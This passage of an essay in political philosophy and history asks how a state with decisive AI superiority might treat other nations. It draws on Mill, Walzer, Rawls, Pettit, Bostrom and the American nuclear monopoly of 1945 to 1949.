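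Mill's rule therefore depends on a prediction. Michael Doyle (2009), in *A Few Words on Mill, Walzer, and Nonintervention*, stresses how much of Mill's reasoning concerns consequences. The mostly discouraging record of imposed democracies bears directly on that reasoning. A state with decisive AI superiority might hope to do better, since it could protect a new democracy from generals and conspirators for as long as it liked. But Mill wrote that a government which needs foreign support to make its own citizens obey "is one which ought not to exist". He meant despots propped up by foreign armies, but the remark applies equally to an elected government that its own people would not defend.

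Mill allowed several exceptions. Outsiders could help a people whom a foreign army was holding down, because that army had already upset the local balance of forces. He thought Britain would have been right to threaten to oppose Russia when it helped Austria crush the Hungarian revolt of 1849. Neighbouring states could impose a compromise in a civil war that neither side could finish. A country that had won a defensive war against a despot could refuse to make peace while the despot remained in power.

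Mill made another exception, which left little of his rule against intervention. He applied the rule only among "civilized" nations and held that "barbarians have no rights as a nation", except a right to treatment that would prepare them to become one. Doyle cites the political theorist Jennifer Pitts, who points out that Mill's category of barbarism included everything from nomadic tribes to bureaucratic empires. Philosophers now reject this exception. Mill had worked until 1858 for the East India Company, through which Britain governed much of India, and his essay defends British conduct there.

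The essay's opening makes the exception look worse. The Cato Institute's *Mill's Rules Guide When America Should Intervene* quotes Mill's description of Britain as a country that no other suspects of aggressive designs, and whose attempts at influence serve others more than itself. Britain had only recently put down a great rebellion in India. Mill was among the most liberal thinkers of his century, yet his account of his country's benevolence left out most of the people it ruled. A democracy that led the world in AI could make the same mistake when deciding which peoples were ready to govern themselves.

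Walzer (1980), in *The Moral Standing of States*, defends non-intervention without the exception for barbarians. He argues that foreigners must presume some "fit" between a people and its government, because they lack the experience to judge the loyalties and resentments that hold a country together. The citizens of a tyranny may rebel whenever they choose, but they may also wait, out of caution or even loyalty, and an invader takes that decision from them. Foreigners may therefore call the government illegitimate, but they must not make war on it.

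Walzer's main example is Nicaragua. The Sandinista rebels lost a campaign against the Somoza government in September 1978 and won the next one in the summer of 1979. In between, they negotiated with other groups to broaden their movement, and had to commit to a certain kind of government in return. Walzer writes that if a foreign army had rescued them in 1978, this bargaining would have stopped, and the foreigners and their favourite faction would have decided the character of the new regime.

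Walzer allows intervention to help a nation in revolt against an empire, to counter another state's intervention, and to stop massacre, enslavement or mass expulsion, but not to end ordinary oppression. Several critics thought this protected tyrants. Richard Wasserstrom asked how an attack aimed narrowly at a government could take anything more from people whom that government had already deprived of their rights. David Luban held that a war is just if it defends basic human rights to security and subsistence without doing disproportionate harm. In *The Romance of the Nation State*, Luban (1980) replied to Walzer that the unified nation-state is a myth that hides class conflict, violence and repression. Luban's objection is hard to answer when a government tortures its people, because the victims gain very little from the fit between that government and the nation's traditions.

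Decisive AI superiority would weaken the limits in both theories. Luban's main limit is proportionality, which rules out many wars because they would kill too many people. Much of that limit would disappear if machines could remove a government without bloodshed. Walzer remarked that if basic rights are demands on all of humanity, states might be bound to fight just wars until they were exhausted. On that view, a state that could not be exhausted might never stop fighting. Even then, Luban's list covers security and subsistence but not elections, so his theory would not permit the removal of an autocrat who kept people safe and fed.

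Walzer's appeal to foreigners' ignorance would also be weaker. He says there are no reliable measures of what people want during a civil war, but a state using a superintelligent system to read a country's private messages might know better than any rebel leader. It could then claim to be carrying out the people's wishes. Walzer could still argue that people are entitled to work out their politics for themselves, even if they do it slowly and badly.

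### Changing minds from abroad

Walzer tested this claim with an invented case. Revolutionaries in Algeria promise a secular democracy but create a brutal religious dictatorship with deep roots in the country's history and culture. Sweden has a chemical that, if added to the water supply, would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats. They would forget their old political and religious culture and feel no loss. Nobody would die, and the new government would respect everyone's rights. Walzer assumes that Swedish social democracy is far better than Algeria's regime, but he is still certain that the Swedes should not use the chemical.

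A leading state that used AI persuasion to turn a foreign public against its rulers would be doing something similar, though how similar would depend on the method. Mill allowed a free country to offer foreign rebels "the moral support of its opinion". Walzer allows argument, and does not rule out all diplomatic and economic pressure. A chatbot that discloses who runs it and answers questions about a massacre the government has censored gives people facts and lets them draw their own conclusions. A million false personas, each designed around one person's fears, would be much closer to the chemical.

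One test of the difference is whether the campaign would still work if its targets knew who was behind it and why. Another is whether the same system could have persuaded them of the opposite just as easily. If it could, a majority against the dictator would be very weak evidence of what Algerians wanted, because it would reflect what the foreign government wanted.

Manipulation would also be a poor way to spread democracy. Elections make rulers answerable to voters only if the voters' opinions are their own. A foreign state that could control those opinions would in effect choose the new government, and could replace it whenever its interests changed.

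A defender of the campaign could reply that the dictator has manipulated the public for years, so foreign persuasion only offsets this, just as Mill thought outsiders could oppose a foreign army. That is a good argument for getting censored facts to people, but it does not justify deceiving them again.

### Cures in exchange for elections

Suppose the leading state offered AI-designed cures and a share of its wealth to any country that held free elections. It would not deceive or invade anyone, but it would still be using its power to change other governments, so this would count as spreading democracy rather than restraint.

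Rawls would reject the offer in some cases. He asks liberal peoples to tolerate what he calls decent peoples, which are not liberal but have no aggressive aims, secure basic human rights, and consult their members through the groups they belong to. His example is an imaginary Muslim country called Kazanistan. Tolerating Kazanistan means leaving it alone and also treating it as an equal, because contempt would cause lasting bitterness and because a people that is respected is more likely to adopt liberal institutions on its own. Rawls therefore thinks a liberal government should not pay other peoples to become more liberal, although private citizens may raise money for that purpose. *Beyond Democracy Promotion* uses his view to argue for abandoning democracy promotion as a policy altogether, and suggests that tolerance could lead to more democracy in the long term.

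Few real autocracies would meet Rawls's conditions. A government that denies its people basic religious freedom, for instance, does not, and Rawls is prepared to consider intervention if the abuses are severe enough. He also describes benevolent absolutisms, which respect most human rights but give people no meaningful part in political decisions. These are neither decent peoples nor aggressors, so someone who accepted Rawls's rule about Kazanistan could still offer them inducements.

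Cosmopolitans, who take individuals rather than peoples as the basic units of justice, think Rawls concedes too much to non-liberal societies. He derives his principles by imagining that representatives of whole peoples choose fair terms without knowing their own people's size or wealth. Nobody speaks for the dissenter in Kazanistan. Cosmopolitans would have the representatives speak for individuals, who would presumably want liberal rights wherever they lived. Rawls answers that this assumes, without argument, that only liberal societies are acceptable.

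Tan (2001), in *Critical Notice*, gives cosmopolitans a reason not to welcome an offer of cures in exchange for elections. Rich countries may attach conditions to aid they send out of humanity, because the resources are theirs. But if justice requires the transfer, the resources already belong to the recipients, and the donor has no more right to set conditions than someone repaying a debt. Tan accepts the philosopher Brian Barry's exception for countries that violate basic human rights or spend vast sums on arms, comparing it to Plato's example of refusing to return a dagger to an owner who has gone mad.

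That exception makes sense for chips and money, which a dictator can turn into weapons, but much less sense for medicine. If a disease kills 100,000 people a year in a country whose ruler refuses the offer for five years, half a million people die without having had any say in the refusal, and they are among the people the leading state says it wants to help. The leading state couldn't cite expense as a reason to withhold a drug, because the design costs almost nothing to share once somebody has it. Withholding luxuries would be easier to defend. But as the gap in health and wealth grew, even a people that preferred its own institutions might feel unable to refuse the offer, which would then be hard to distinguish from compulsion.

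### Restraint and the kindly master

Suppose the leading state disarmed nobody, shared its cures freely and left every foreign government in place. The philosopher Philip Pettit would still consider other peoples unfree. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is dominated when someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kindly master may go years without being beaten or ordered about, but the slave still depends on the master's goodwill and has reason to flatter him.

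Pettit later applied the same idea to states, proposing that international bodies and alliances among weaker states protect them from stronger ones. Alliances could not protect them from a state with a decisive strategic advantage. That state's own courts and voters might hold it back, but other countries would not control those courts or voters, so they would still be under its power.

The leading state could give other countries real control over its power. It might share authority over its most capable AI, so that it could not act abroad without their consent, or help them build defences that it could not overcome. Either would meet Pettit's standard if the leading state could not take it back. But it would then have lost its decisive strategic advantage, so no state can meet the standard and keep that advantage.

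Some philosophers reject the standard. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer hold that a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away very little freedom. Thomas Simpson, in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), argues that any group strong enough to restrain a would-be master could become a master itself. A coalition of states able to restrain the leading state could likewise dominate any one of its members.

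Canada illustrates the disagreement. For generations Canadians had little reason to fear an American invasion, although they could not have stopped one, and on Carter's and Kramer's view this vulnerability took away almost none of their freedom. Then Donald Trump, returning to the presidency in 2025, talked of making Canada the fifty-first state. The president's wishes had changed while the balance of power had not. Pettit can explain why Canadians had been vulnerable all along. Carter and Kramer can reply that the danger grew only when interference became more likely. The two views may differ little in practice over a year or two, but if an advantage lasted for centuries, many governments would hold it in turn, and nobody could be nearly certain that all of them would be kind.

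### Making democracy permanent

A government that worried about its successors might try to bind them. The strongest reason for doing so is that a fall into tyranny could be permanent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a democratic world has a 0.1% chance each year of falling under a tyranny that AI makes impossible to remove. The chance that it is still free after *n* years is

0.999ⁿ

which is about 90% after a century, 37% after a thousand years and less than 1% after five thousand. If the annual risk never falls, even a very small one makes the loss of democracy almost certain in the end. Entrenchment would be a way of bringing the risk down towards zero.

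The case against entrenchment is that people who make their institutions permanent also make their mistakes permanent, and bind later generations who had no say. The United States of 1850 was one of the most democratic countries of its time. If it had made its institutions permanent then, it would have kept slavery and continued to deny women the vote.

The German constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, contains a mild form of entrenchment. Parliament can amend most of it with two-thirds majorities in both chambers. Under Article 79(3), however, no majority can abolish the division of the country into states, end the states' part in making laws, or alter the principles of Article 1, which protects human dignity, or Article 20, which makes Germany a democratic and social federal state under the rule of law. The drafters had seen the Reichstag pass the Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's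 government make laws without parliament. The act received the two-thirds majority that the Weimar constitution required, after the Nazis had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies and intimidated many of the others.

Article 79(3) blocks that route. A would-be dictator would now have to break the constitution, and judges, officials and soldiers would know he had. The principles it protects are also general enough to leave room for correction. In 1957, West Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the criminal ban on sex between men, although Article 1 already protected human dignity. Parliament relaxed the ban in 1969 and removed the last of it in 1994, without changing Article 1.

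The clause is easier to criticise in other respects. It makes federalism permanent, though France is a democracy without it. Only four of the sixty-five voting members of the council that drafted the Basic Law were women. German voters have never approved the Basic Law in a referendum, and about sixteen million East Germans came under it in 1990 because the parliament they had just elected voted to join the Federal Republic. Article 146 lets the German people replace the whole Basic Law with a new constitution, though lawyers disagree about whether the new one could drop the protected principles. In any case, Article 79(3) works only while people are willing to obey it, so a generation determined to get rid of it could do so.

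AI might take that possibility away. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ask how long an institution could last if AGI systems ran it. Human institutions drift because founders die, their successors want other things, officials reinterpret the rules and subjects rebel. An AGI-run institution could store many digital copies of its aims and correct any errors in them. It could restart earlier versions of its AI systems to check whether the current ones had drifted, or to settle how an old rule applied to a new case. If it also had overwhelming economic and military power, no rival or rebellion could remove it. *AGI and Lock-In* concludes that such an institution could probably pursue its original aims for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. This is a claim about technical feasibility, and it depends on developers being able to give AGI stable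 aims, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

This kind of stability could do great harm if applied to Article 79(3). Machine judges that could consult a faithful copy of the drafters' views would probably have kept reading Article 1 as people read it in 1949, and the ban on sex between men might have survived indefinitely. Germans were able to correct the mistake because the people who interpreted and applied the constitution changed over time.

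MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in the Forethought paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, treat the lock-in of values as a separate challenge from AI takeover and the concentration of power, so a society could avoid both of those and still lock in the wrong values. They also worry that if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade, people would face a series of hard-to-reverse decisions while still thinking and deliberating at their ordinary speed. In their thought experiment, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. At ten times the usual pace of change, nearly seven years' worth of new technology would have arrived during the roughly eight months that the drafting council for the Basic Law worked.

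MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that societies will also need rules on new questions, including what rights digital beings have and who may claim resources in space. A constitution entrenched today would probably give digital minds no vote, which would be a grave injustice if some of them were conscious and capable of judgement. Giving every digital mind a vote could be just as bad, because whoever could afford to make the most copies would win every election.

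They do not think everything should wait, because some agreements, such as one to share power after AGI arrives, may be possible only beforehand, while nobody knows who will come out ahead. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill calls a related difficulty the lock-in paradox: people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. The most defensible institutions to lock in are those that let people discover and undo mistakes, such as free elections, free speech and the right to leave. Other arrangements could include an expiry date, as some proposals for governing an AGI project already do.

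Someone would have to enforce even this limited entrenchment. If one state enforced free elections everywhere, nobody could stop it when it misjudged an election. Walzer warns that brutal politics would be more dangerous on a global scale than within separate countries, because there would be "no place left for political refuge" and no examples of alternatives. Amodei's hope of an "eternal 1991" faces this problem, and would face others before it could begin. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* asks how China and every other country would react to an explicit plan for lasting American hegemony, and whether Americans are confident enough in the plan to risk starting a war.

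### If autocracy becomes unacceptable

Amodei proposes a taboo on AI-powered repression. He then goes further and suggests that autocracy itself may become unacceptable after powerful AI, much as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution.

The suggestion is a serious challenge to Mill and Walzer, because both assume that rulers need the cooperation of a large part of the population. For Mill, a people shows its readiness for freedom by defeating its own oppressors. Walzer argues that soldiers and police "come from families, villages, neighborhoods, classes", so a government that survives a long revolt must have some support. A government with automated police could survive without any. Its people might risk everything for freedom and still have no chance, so foreigners could not judge from the absence of a successful revolt whether they accepted their rulers. Mill allowed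 outsiders to help when a foreign army was holding a people down, and automated police would upset the balance of forces inside a country in much the same way.

This reasoning would cover a government that had automated its police, or an elected government that had made itself impossible to remove, but not a monarchy that still depended on the loyalty of its soldiers. Amodei's suggestion also leaves open who may act on it. Subjects who find autocracy unacceptable may rebel, as Walzer already allows. But foreign governments that find it unacceptable might claim a right to remove rulers anywhere, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage would be the judge of its own claim.

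The taboo Amodei proposes is easier to defend than the stronger suggestion. A ban on automated repression that also bound the leading state would leave each people able to resist its rulers, without deciding in advance what should replace them. Imposing the ban on an unwilling government would still be intervention, but it would aim to restore rulers' dependence on their people, which was much of Mill's and Walzer's reason for leaving other countries alone.

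## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years after it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It did not use them again, and it did not conquer the Soviet Union or force it to disarm, although American leaders came to see that country as their main enemy. These years are the closest historical test of the restraint that Aschenbrenner expects from a democracy with superintelligence. Their value as a test depends on the size of the American advantage, which was smaller than most people believed at the time.

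### What the bomb could do

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives official totals of two bombs in 1945 and 170 in 1949. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, but both series start near zero. In April 1947 the stockpile probably consisted of parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled. Battle's *Atomic Cowboys* (2026) compares the stockpile with the war plans of the time, which often called for more bombs than the country had.

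| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Bombs (Gartner) | Total yield in megatons | War plans and their atomic targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 | – |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 | Pincher: 17 oil-producing cities |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 | Broiler: 34 bombs on 24 cities |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 | Halfmoon: about 70 bombs to destroy 72% of oil production |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 | Trojan: 147 bombs on 70 cities; Offtackle: 220 bombs on 104 cities |

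The whole arsenal of 1949 had less than a third of the explosive power of one hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in March 1954.

Delivering the bombs would have been harder than making them. Avey (2019), in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, estimates that only thirty to thirty-five aircraft could carry an atomic bomb between 1946 and mid-1948, all of them B-29s that needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. Battle counts twenty-two such aircraft in 1947. In mid-1948 the assembly teams could prepare only two bombs a day, so the fifty in the stockpile that year would have taken more than three weeks. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack, and no crew hit its target. Over 303 practice runs, the typical miss was 10,100 feet, or nearly two miles, which was too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to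 be effective.

War planners did not expect a quick victory. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that they saw the atomic bomb as a more powerful way to destroy the industry that supplied an enemy's army, as bombers had done in Germany and Japan. The Soviet army would have been advancing in the meantime. The Soviet Union had about 175 divisions, and the United States had the equivalent of two in Germany. In November 1948 the National Security Council accepted an estimate that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months.

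In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry and kill as many as 2.7 million people. The committee did not think this would make the Soviet Union surrender, and warned that it might unite the population behind the government. A later study of the Offtackle war plan found that the air force could support only a third of the required flights and might lose half its bombers in a daylight raid.

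### What the United States did with it

The United States shrank its military during its nuclear monopoly, whereas a government that intended to dominate the world would have spent those years building bombs and bombers. It cut its armed forces from about twelve million people in 1945 to about one and a half million in 1947. By Battle's account, the air force shrank from 230 groups to 55, and only two of those were ready to fight. For the 1950 budget the services asked for $29 billion, and President Harry Truman limited them to about half of that, partly because he feared that rearmament would provoke the Soviet Union into war.

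The United States also offered to give up its monopoly. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed an international agency that would control uranium and thorium mining and all dangerous nuclear work. The permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto over the punishment of violators. Once the system was working, the United States would destroy its bombs. The Soviet Union proposed instead that every country first renounce nuclear weapons and destroy any it had, and discuss inspection later. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out because the Soviet Union did not consent to it.

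Bostrom attributes Stalin's refusal to the voting rules. The Soviet Union and its allies were a minority in both the Security Council and the General Assembly, so without a veto they would have had no protection against a hostile majority. The timetable was also unattractive because the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. If the arrangement had broken down, only the Americans would have known how to build more. Stalin had in any case started a crash programme to build his own bomb as soon as the war ended.

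Few states have offered to hand over a weapon of this importance, so the plan is evidence of good intentions. But under the plan, the United States would have kept its advantage until all other states had given up the chance to match it. A state with a lead in AI could sincerely propose international control on similar terms, and its rivals could have similar reasons to refuse.

American officials sometimes hinted at using the bomb to get their way. At a meeting in London in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if Molotov did not stop stalling. Molotov took a hard line at the meeting to show that the bomb did not frighten his government.

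The most serious confrontation began in June 1948, when the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. It wanted to stop the Western powers from creating a separate West German state. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Truman did not threaten a nuclear attack or send troops to reopen the roads by force. He did send sixty B-29s to Britain, but they could not carry atomic bombs, and Soviet intelligence probably knew this.

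The monopoly therefore failed to prevent the blockade, though Avey argues that it made Stalin more careful in conducting it. Soviet forces left the air corridors open, although they could have badly disrupted the airlift by jamming Western radar. The historian Marc Trachtenberg notes that Soviet officials kept working with Western ones at the centre that managed flights into the city. Stalin had other reasons for caution, and Avey concedes that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered a possible American nuclear response during the crisis. He agrees with the historian David Holloway that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union less willing to use force, but also less willing to compromise because it feared looking weak.

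### The case for striking first

In *Nuclear Monopoly*, Quester questions the assumption, now common among Americans, that their country would never have considered a preventive war, and he sets out the argument for one. A war fought in the 1940s with a few crude bombs on one side might have prevented a later war fought with hydrogen bombs on both. Suppose the early war would have killed 20 million people and the later one 400 million. Counting only lives, the early war would have been the lesser evil if it removed a greater than 5% risk of the later one. Somebody who had lived through two world wars could easily have thought the risk was higher. The later war has not happened, even though the United States did not attack, so the millions of deaths from an attack would not have been needed to prevent it.

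Some people who found this argument persuasive were not militarists. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had long opposed wars and later campaigned against nuclear weapons, wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped shape American nuclear strategy, reportedly said that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

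Members of the armed forces often presented the idea as defence. A 1947 report on the air war against Japan, written mainly by General Orvil Anderson, argued that an enemy commits "an overt act of war" by building a force intended for America's eventual destruction, and that destroying the force first would therefore be defensive. By this definition, almost any rival's arms programme would justify an attack, and a government could apply the same reasoning to a rival's AI laboratory.

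In December 1947 the board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States revise what it counted as aggression, so that its forces could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that Truman should consider this and marked the relevant paragraphs for him. Truman never adopted the proposal, and wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

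The loudest public calls for preventive war came after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". He acknowledged that this meant "reversing the traditional attitude of a democracy". The State Department disowned the speech, but Matthews kept his job for almost another year. Soon afterwards Anderson, who by then ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the head of the air force removed him. Gentile quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie's later judgement that before 1950 preventive war was a live issue for "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans.

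The government's fullest answer was in NSC-68, a secret review of national strategy. Paul Nitze, a State Department official, led the team that wrote it between February and April 1950, after the first Soviet test, according to the chapter *NSC-68* in a biography of him. The review rejected war, one of the four courses it considered, because an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet government surrender and Soviet forces would still be able to take most of Europe and Asia. Many Americans would also find a surprise attack repugnant, and responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive". The review made an exception for a counter-attack against an attack that was already on its way or about to come, which is roughly the limit on self-defence that restraint requires.

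### Why the United States held back

Wellerstein (2025) argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Truman himself, at least, was morally unwilling to use the bomb again. In July 1948, a month into the Berlin blockade, the defence secretary and the service chiefs asked Truman to transfer the atomic bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the military. Truman replied that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet that he would not transfer the bombs. He had already told the commissioners that he never wanted to order the use of such a weapon again. Wellerstein's explanation for this aversion, as summarised by Thomas (2026) in *Q&A*, is that Truman understood only after the attack that Hiroshima was a city rather than a military base.

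Truman's refusal had limits. In September 1948, while approving a policy that reserved the decision to the president, he told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to use the bomb but would do so if necessary. In January 1952, frustrated by the Korean War, he wrote in his diary about an ultimatum threatening to destroy Soviet and Chinese cities, but he never sent it. His conscience seems to have mattered a great deal, which weakens the case for crediting democracy. Civilian custody and presidential control were democratic institutions, but they worked as restraints because Truman wanted restraint. The same arrangement would have let a more aggressive president order an attack.

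Public opinion was a weaker restraint. Gentile thinks the American ideal of never striking first helped keep preventive war from becoming policy and made officials cautious about advocating it. But the public knew very little about the weapons. In a 1949 speech quoted in FAS's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that had put the bombs under civilian control, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He complained that only a few officials knew. Voters might not have objected to the bombs' use either, since modern survey experiments find many Americans willing to approve of nuclear strikes in some circumstances.

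The practical explanations are also strong. Until 1948 the United States had too few bombs to win a war, partly by choice. Technical problems hampered production at the Hanford plutonium works, but the increase from four bombs built in 1947 to 123 in 1949 suggests that the country could have built more sooner if the government had wanted a large arsenal. Even if an attack had succeeded, the Soviet army could have occupied the Western European countries that the United States was trying to protect. Americans would have had to mobilise again to retake them, which they did not want to do. In January 1946 thousands of American soldiers overseas had demonstrated to be sent home.

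Finally, American officials thought the monopoly would last for years, and a government that expects to stay ahead that long has little reason to start a terrible war right away. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, says the new intelligence services gave no warning that the monopoly was about to end.

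The events of 1950 partly test this last explanation. By then the US government knew it had been wrong, and it had about 300 bombs, while the Soviet Union had very few and no good way of delivering them to American cities. The US government still rejected preventive war. False confidence may explain why preventive war was little discussed before 1949, but it cannot explain the later decision to reject it. The other explanations all still applied, and Nitze's team relied on several of them together. Since the practical reasons might have been enough by themselves, nobody can tell from this record whether the moral ones would have been.

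### Whether the advantage was ever decisive

A sceptic could object that the United States never had a decisive strategic advantage, so its conduct is no evidence of what a state would do with one. Battle calls the early atomic force a "paper tiger". If the United States could not have forced the Soviet Union to surrender, or stopped it from taking Paris, holding back was only prudent, and a cautious autocracy might have done the same. No autocracy has ever had a nuclear monopoly, so we cannot compare the American record with that of an autocracy in the same position.

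The objection is right about the forces that existed. But Bostrom also considers what the United States could have built, and says it may have had a decisive military advantage "or been in a position to achieve" one. He describes how the United States could have enlarged its arsenal through an all-out effort and then threatened to destroy the industry of any country that began a nuclear programme. Soviet leaders took even a small arsenal seriously. Andrei Gromyko, later the foreign minister, recalled that the general staff feared what the Americans could do with ten or fifteen bombs.

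The United States made no such effort during its monopoly. This is useful evidence about a democracy's ambitions, because Davidson's analysis of economic growth suggests that a leader in AI would also need a deliberate effort to turn its lead into dominance. But the evidence comes from one country, at a time when its people were tired of war and its economy was already by far the largest in the world.

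The American record after 1949 is less reassuring. In *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), Gavin writes that for about fifteen years after losing its monopoly, the United States tried to have far more deliverable nuclear weapons than anyone else, and that it never permanently gave up seeking superiority. Its stockpile grew from 299 weapons in 1950 to 18,638 in 1960. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), Trachtenberg finds that interest in preventive war was surprisingly widespread between 1949 and 1954, and argues that American policy became more assertive as rearmament improved the military balance. In September 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower suggested to his secretary of state that, if the arms race became unbearable, the country might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the most favourable moment. His administration formally ruled out preventive war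 the following year. The United States had also rejected preventive war in 1950, but it was much stronger by 1954, so the later decision is better evidence of restraint than anything that happened during the monopoly, although an attack in 1954 would still have killed a very large number of people.

### Bostrom's reasons and a bloodless victory

Bostrom uses the monopoly to introduce his reasons for thinking that people might refrain from creating a singleton in situations where an AI acting for itself might not. A state with superintelligence would fall between these cases, because people would still choose the goals while machines did much of the planning and fighting. Bostrom's most troubling example is a country so far ahead that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone and with almost no damage.

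One reason is that human aims are bounded. Bostrom observes that a state will typically not risk all its territory for a 10% chance of making it ten times larger. On average it would end up with the same amount of territory, but losing everything would hurt far more than the gain would help. This makes governments avoid gambles, and attacking the Soviet Union in 1948 would have been a huge gamble. A state that could disarm its rivals safely would not be gambling. Even if it wanted no more land, it would still want security, and each foreign missile it disabled would make it safer. Bounded aims might matter more once rivals were disarmed, since a rich and safe country would gain little by governing everyone else.

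People also follow rules and act out roles, even when another choice would get them more. Whether this would restrain the leading state depends on the rule. Truman objected to the bomb because it killed women and children, which pressing the button would not do. A rule against striking first, or against overriding other countries' independence, would still forbid pressing it. But such rules have less emotional force when there are no victims to picture, and an official could describe the act as the greatest disarmament agreement in history even though the other countries had not agreed to it.

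Bostrom's third reason is uncertainty. Revolutions often disappoint the people who make them, so leaders hesitate to do something irreversible that nobody has tried. Superintelligence could remove much of the uncertainty about whether an operation would work. It would help less with predicting how other peoples would feel thirty years after being disarmed, or with judging whether the leading state had any right to disarm them. It could also make leaders overconfident. In 1949 American leaders trusted an intelligence estimate that was wrong by four years, and a government might trust a superintelligent system's forecast even more readily, particularly if nobody else could check it.

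Bostrom argues that potential conspirators have a reason to uphold the existing rules, because any of them could become a later victim. If sixty people in a group of a hundred seize power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty could later push out the other twenty-five, and then twenty of the thirty-five could push out the other fifteen. This argument does not apply well to a state acting against foreigners, because disarming Russia or China would not obviously threaten any American's rights. Coordination was difficult in a broader sense in the 1940s, when a nuclear attack required the cooperation of air crews, assembly teams, allied governments with suitable runways and a civilian commission that held the bombs. An automated operation might need only a few officials, which would give the rest of the country a new reason to worry, since those officials could use the same systems at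 home.

The danger of using force was the clearest reason for American restraint in the 1940s, and Bostrom's example removes most of it. He concludes that a power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage would be more likely to use it to form a singleton. He also doubts that there would be a convincing moral objection if the leading state persuaded other peoples to disarm and replaced national rivalries with a fair and representative world government. Walzer's objection to the Swedish chemical would apply if the persuasion were manipulative. Even with the button, leaders would still risk failure and the anger of allies, and they could not be sure how large these risks were until they had pressed it. But in 1946 the United States had to ask for Soviet consent because the alternative was a war that it might not win. A state that could disarm its rivals without a war would ask for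 their consent only if it believed that they were entitled to refuse.

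## American use of force since the Cold War ended

During its nuclear monopoly, the United States still faced a Soviet army that could have taken most of Europe. After the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the United States faced no comparable opposing force. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth write in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* that no other great power has had such military, economic, technological and geographical advantages.

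Political scientists call a world with only one great power unipolar. In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro divides the other states in such a world into major and minor powers. Major powers, which include every other country with nuclear weapons, can deter the strongest state because they have a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war, while minor powers cannot. Monteiro adds that if the strongest state could control how all the others behaved abroad, the world would no longer be unipolar and his theory would not apply. The United States has never had that much power, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage would. American conduct since 1991 is therefore evidence of how a democracy behaves with very large but incomplete superiority.

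### Counting wars and interventions

By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war in thirteen of the twenty-two years after 1989, or 59%. On the figures he uses, it had been at war in about 15% of the years before that. He takes his list of wars between states from the Correlates of War dataset, which leaves out conflicts with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths. The American wars counted after 1989 are those over Kuwait in 1991, over Kosovo in 1999, in Afghanistan from 2001 and in Iraq from 2003 to 2010.

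Both percentages need careful interpretation. The earlier one is based on about 33 years of war, too few to include most of the campaigns against Native American peoples. The war in Afghanistan accounts for eleven of the thirteen years in the later one, so a single decision to invade produced most of the total.

Counting separate interventions reduces the influence of any one long war. In *Introducing the Military Intervention Project*, Kushi and Toft (2023) present a dataset of every American military intervention they could document between 1776 and 2019. It includes threats and displays of force as well as fighting, so sending an aircraft carrier to the Caribbean as a warning and invading Iraq can each count as one intervention. Tufts Now (2023) reports that the project counted 393 interventions, including more than 200 since 1945, 114 after 1989 and 72 since 2000.

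| Period | Interventions | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1776–1945 | about 190 | 1.1 |
| 1946–1989 | about 90 | 2 |
| 1990–1999 | 42 | 4.2 |
| 2000–2019 | 72 | 3.6 |

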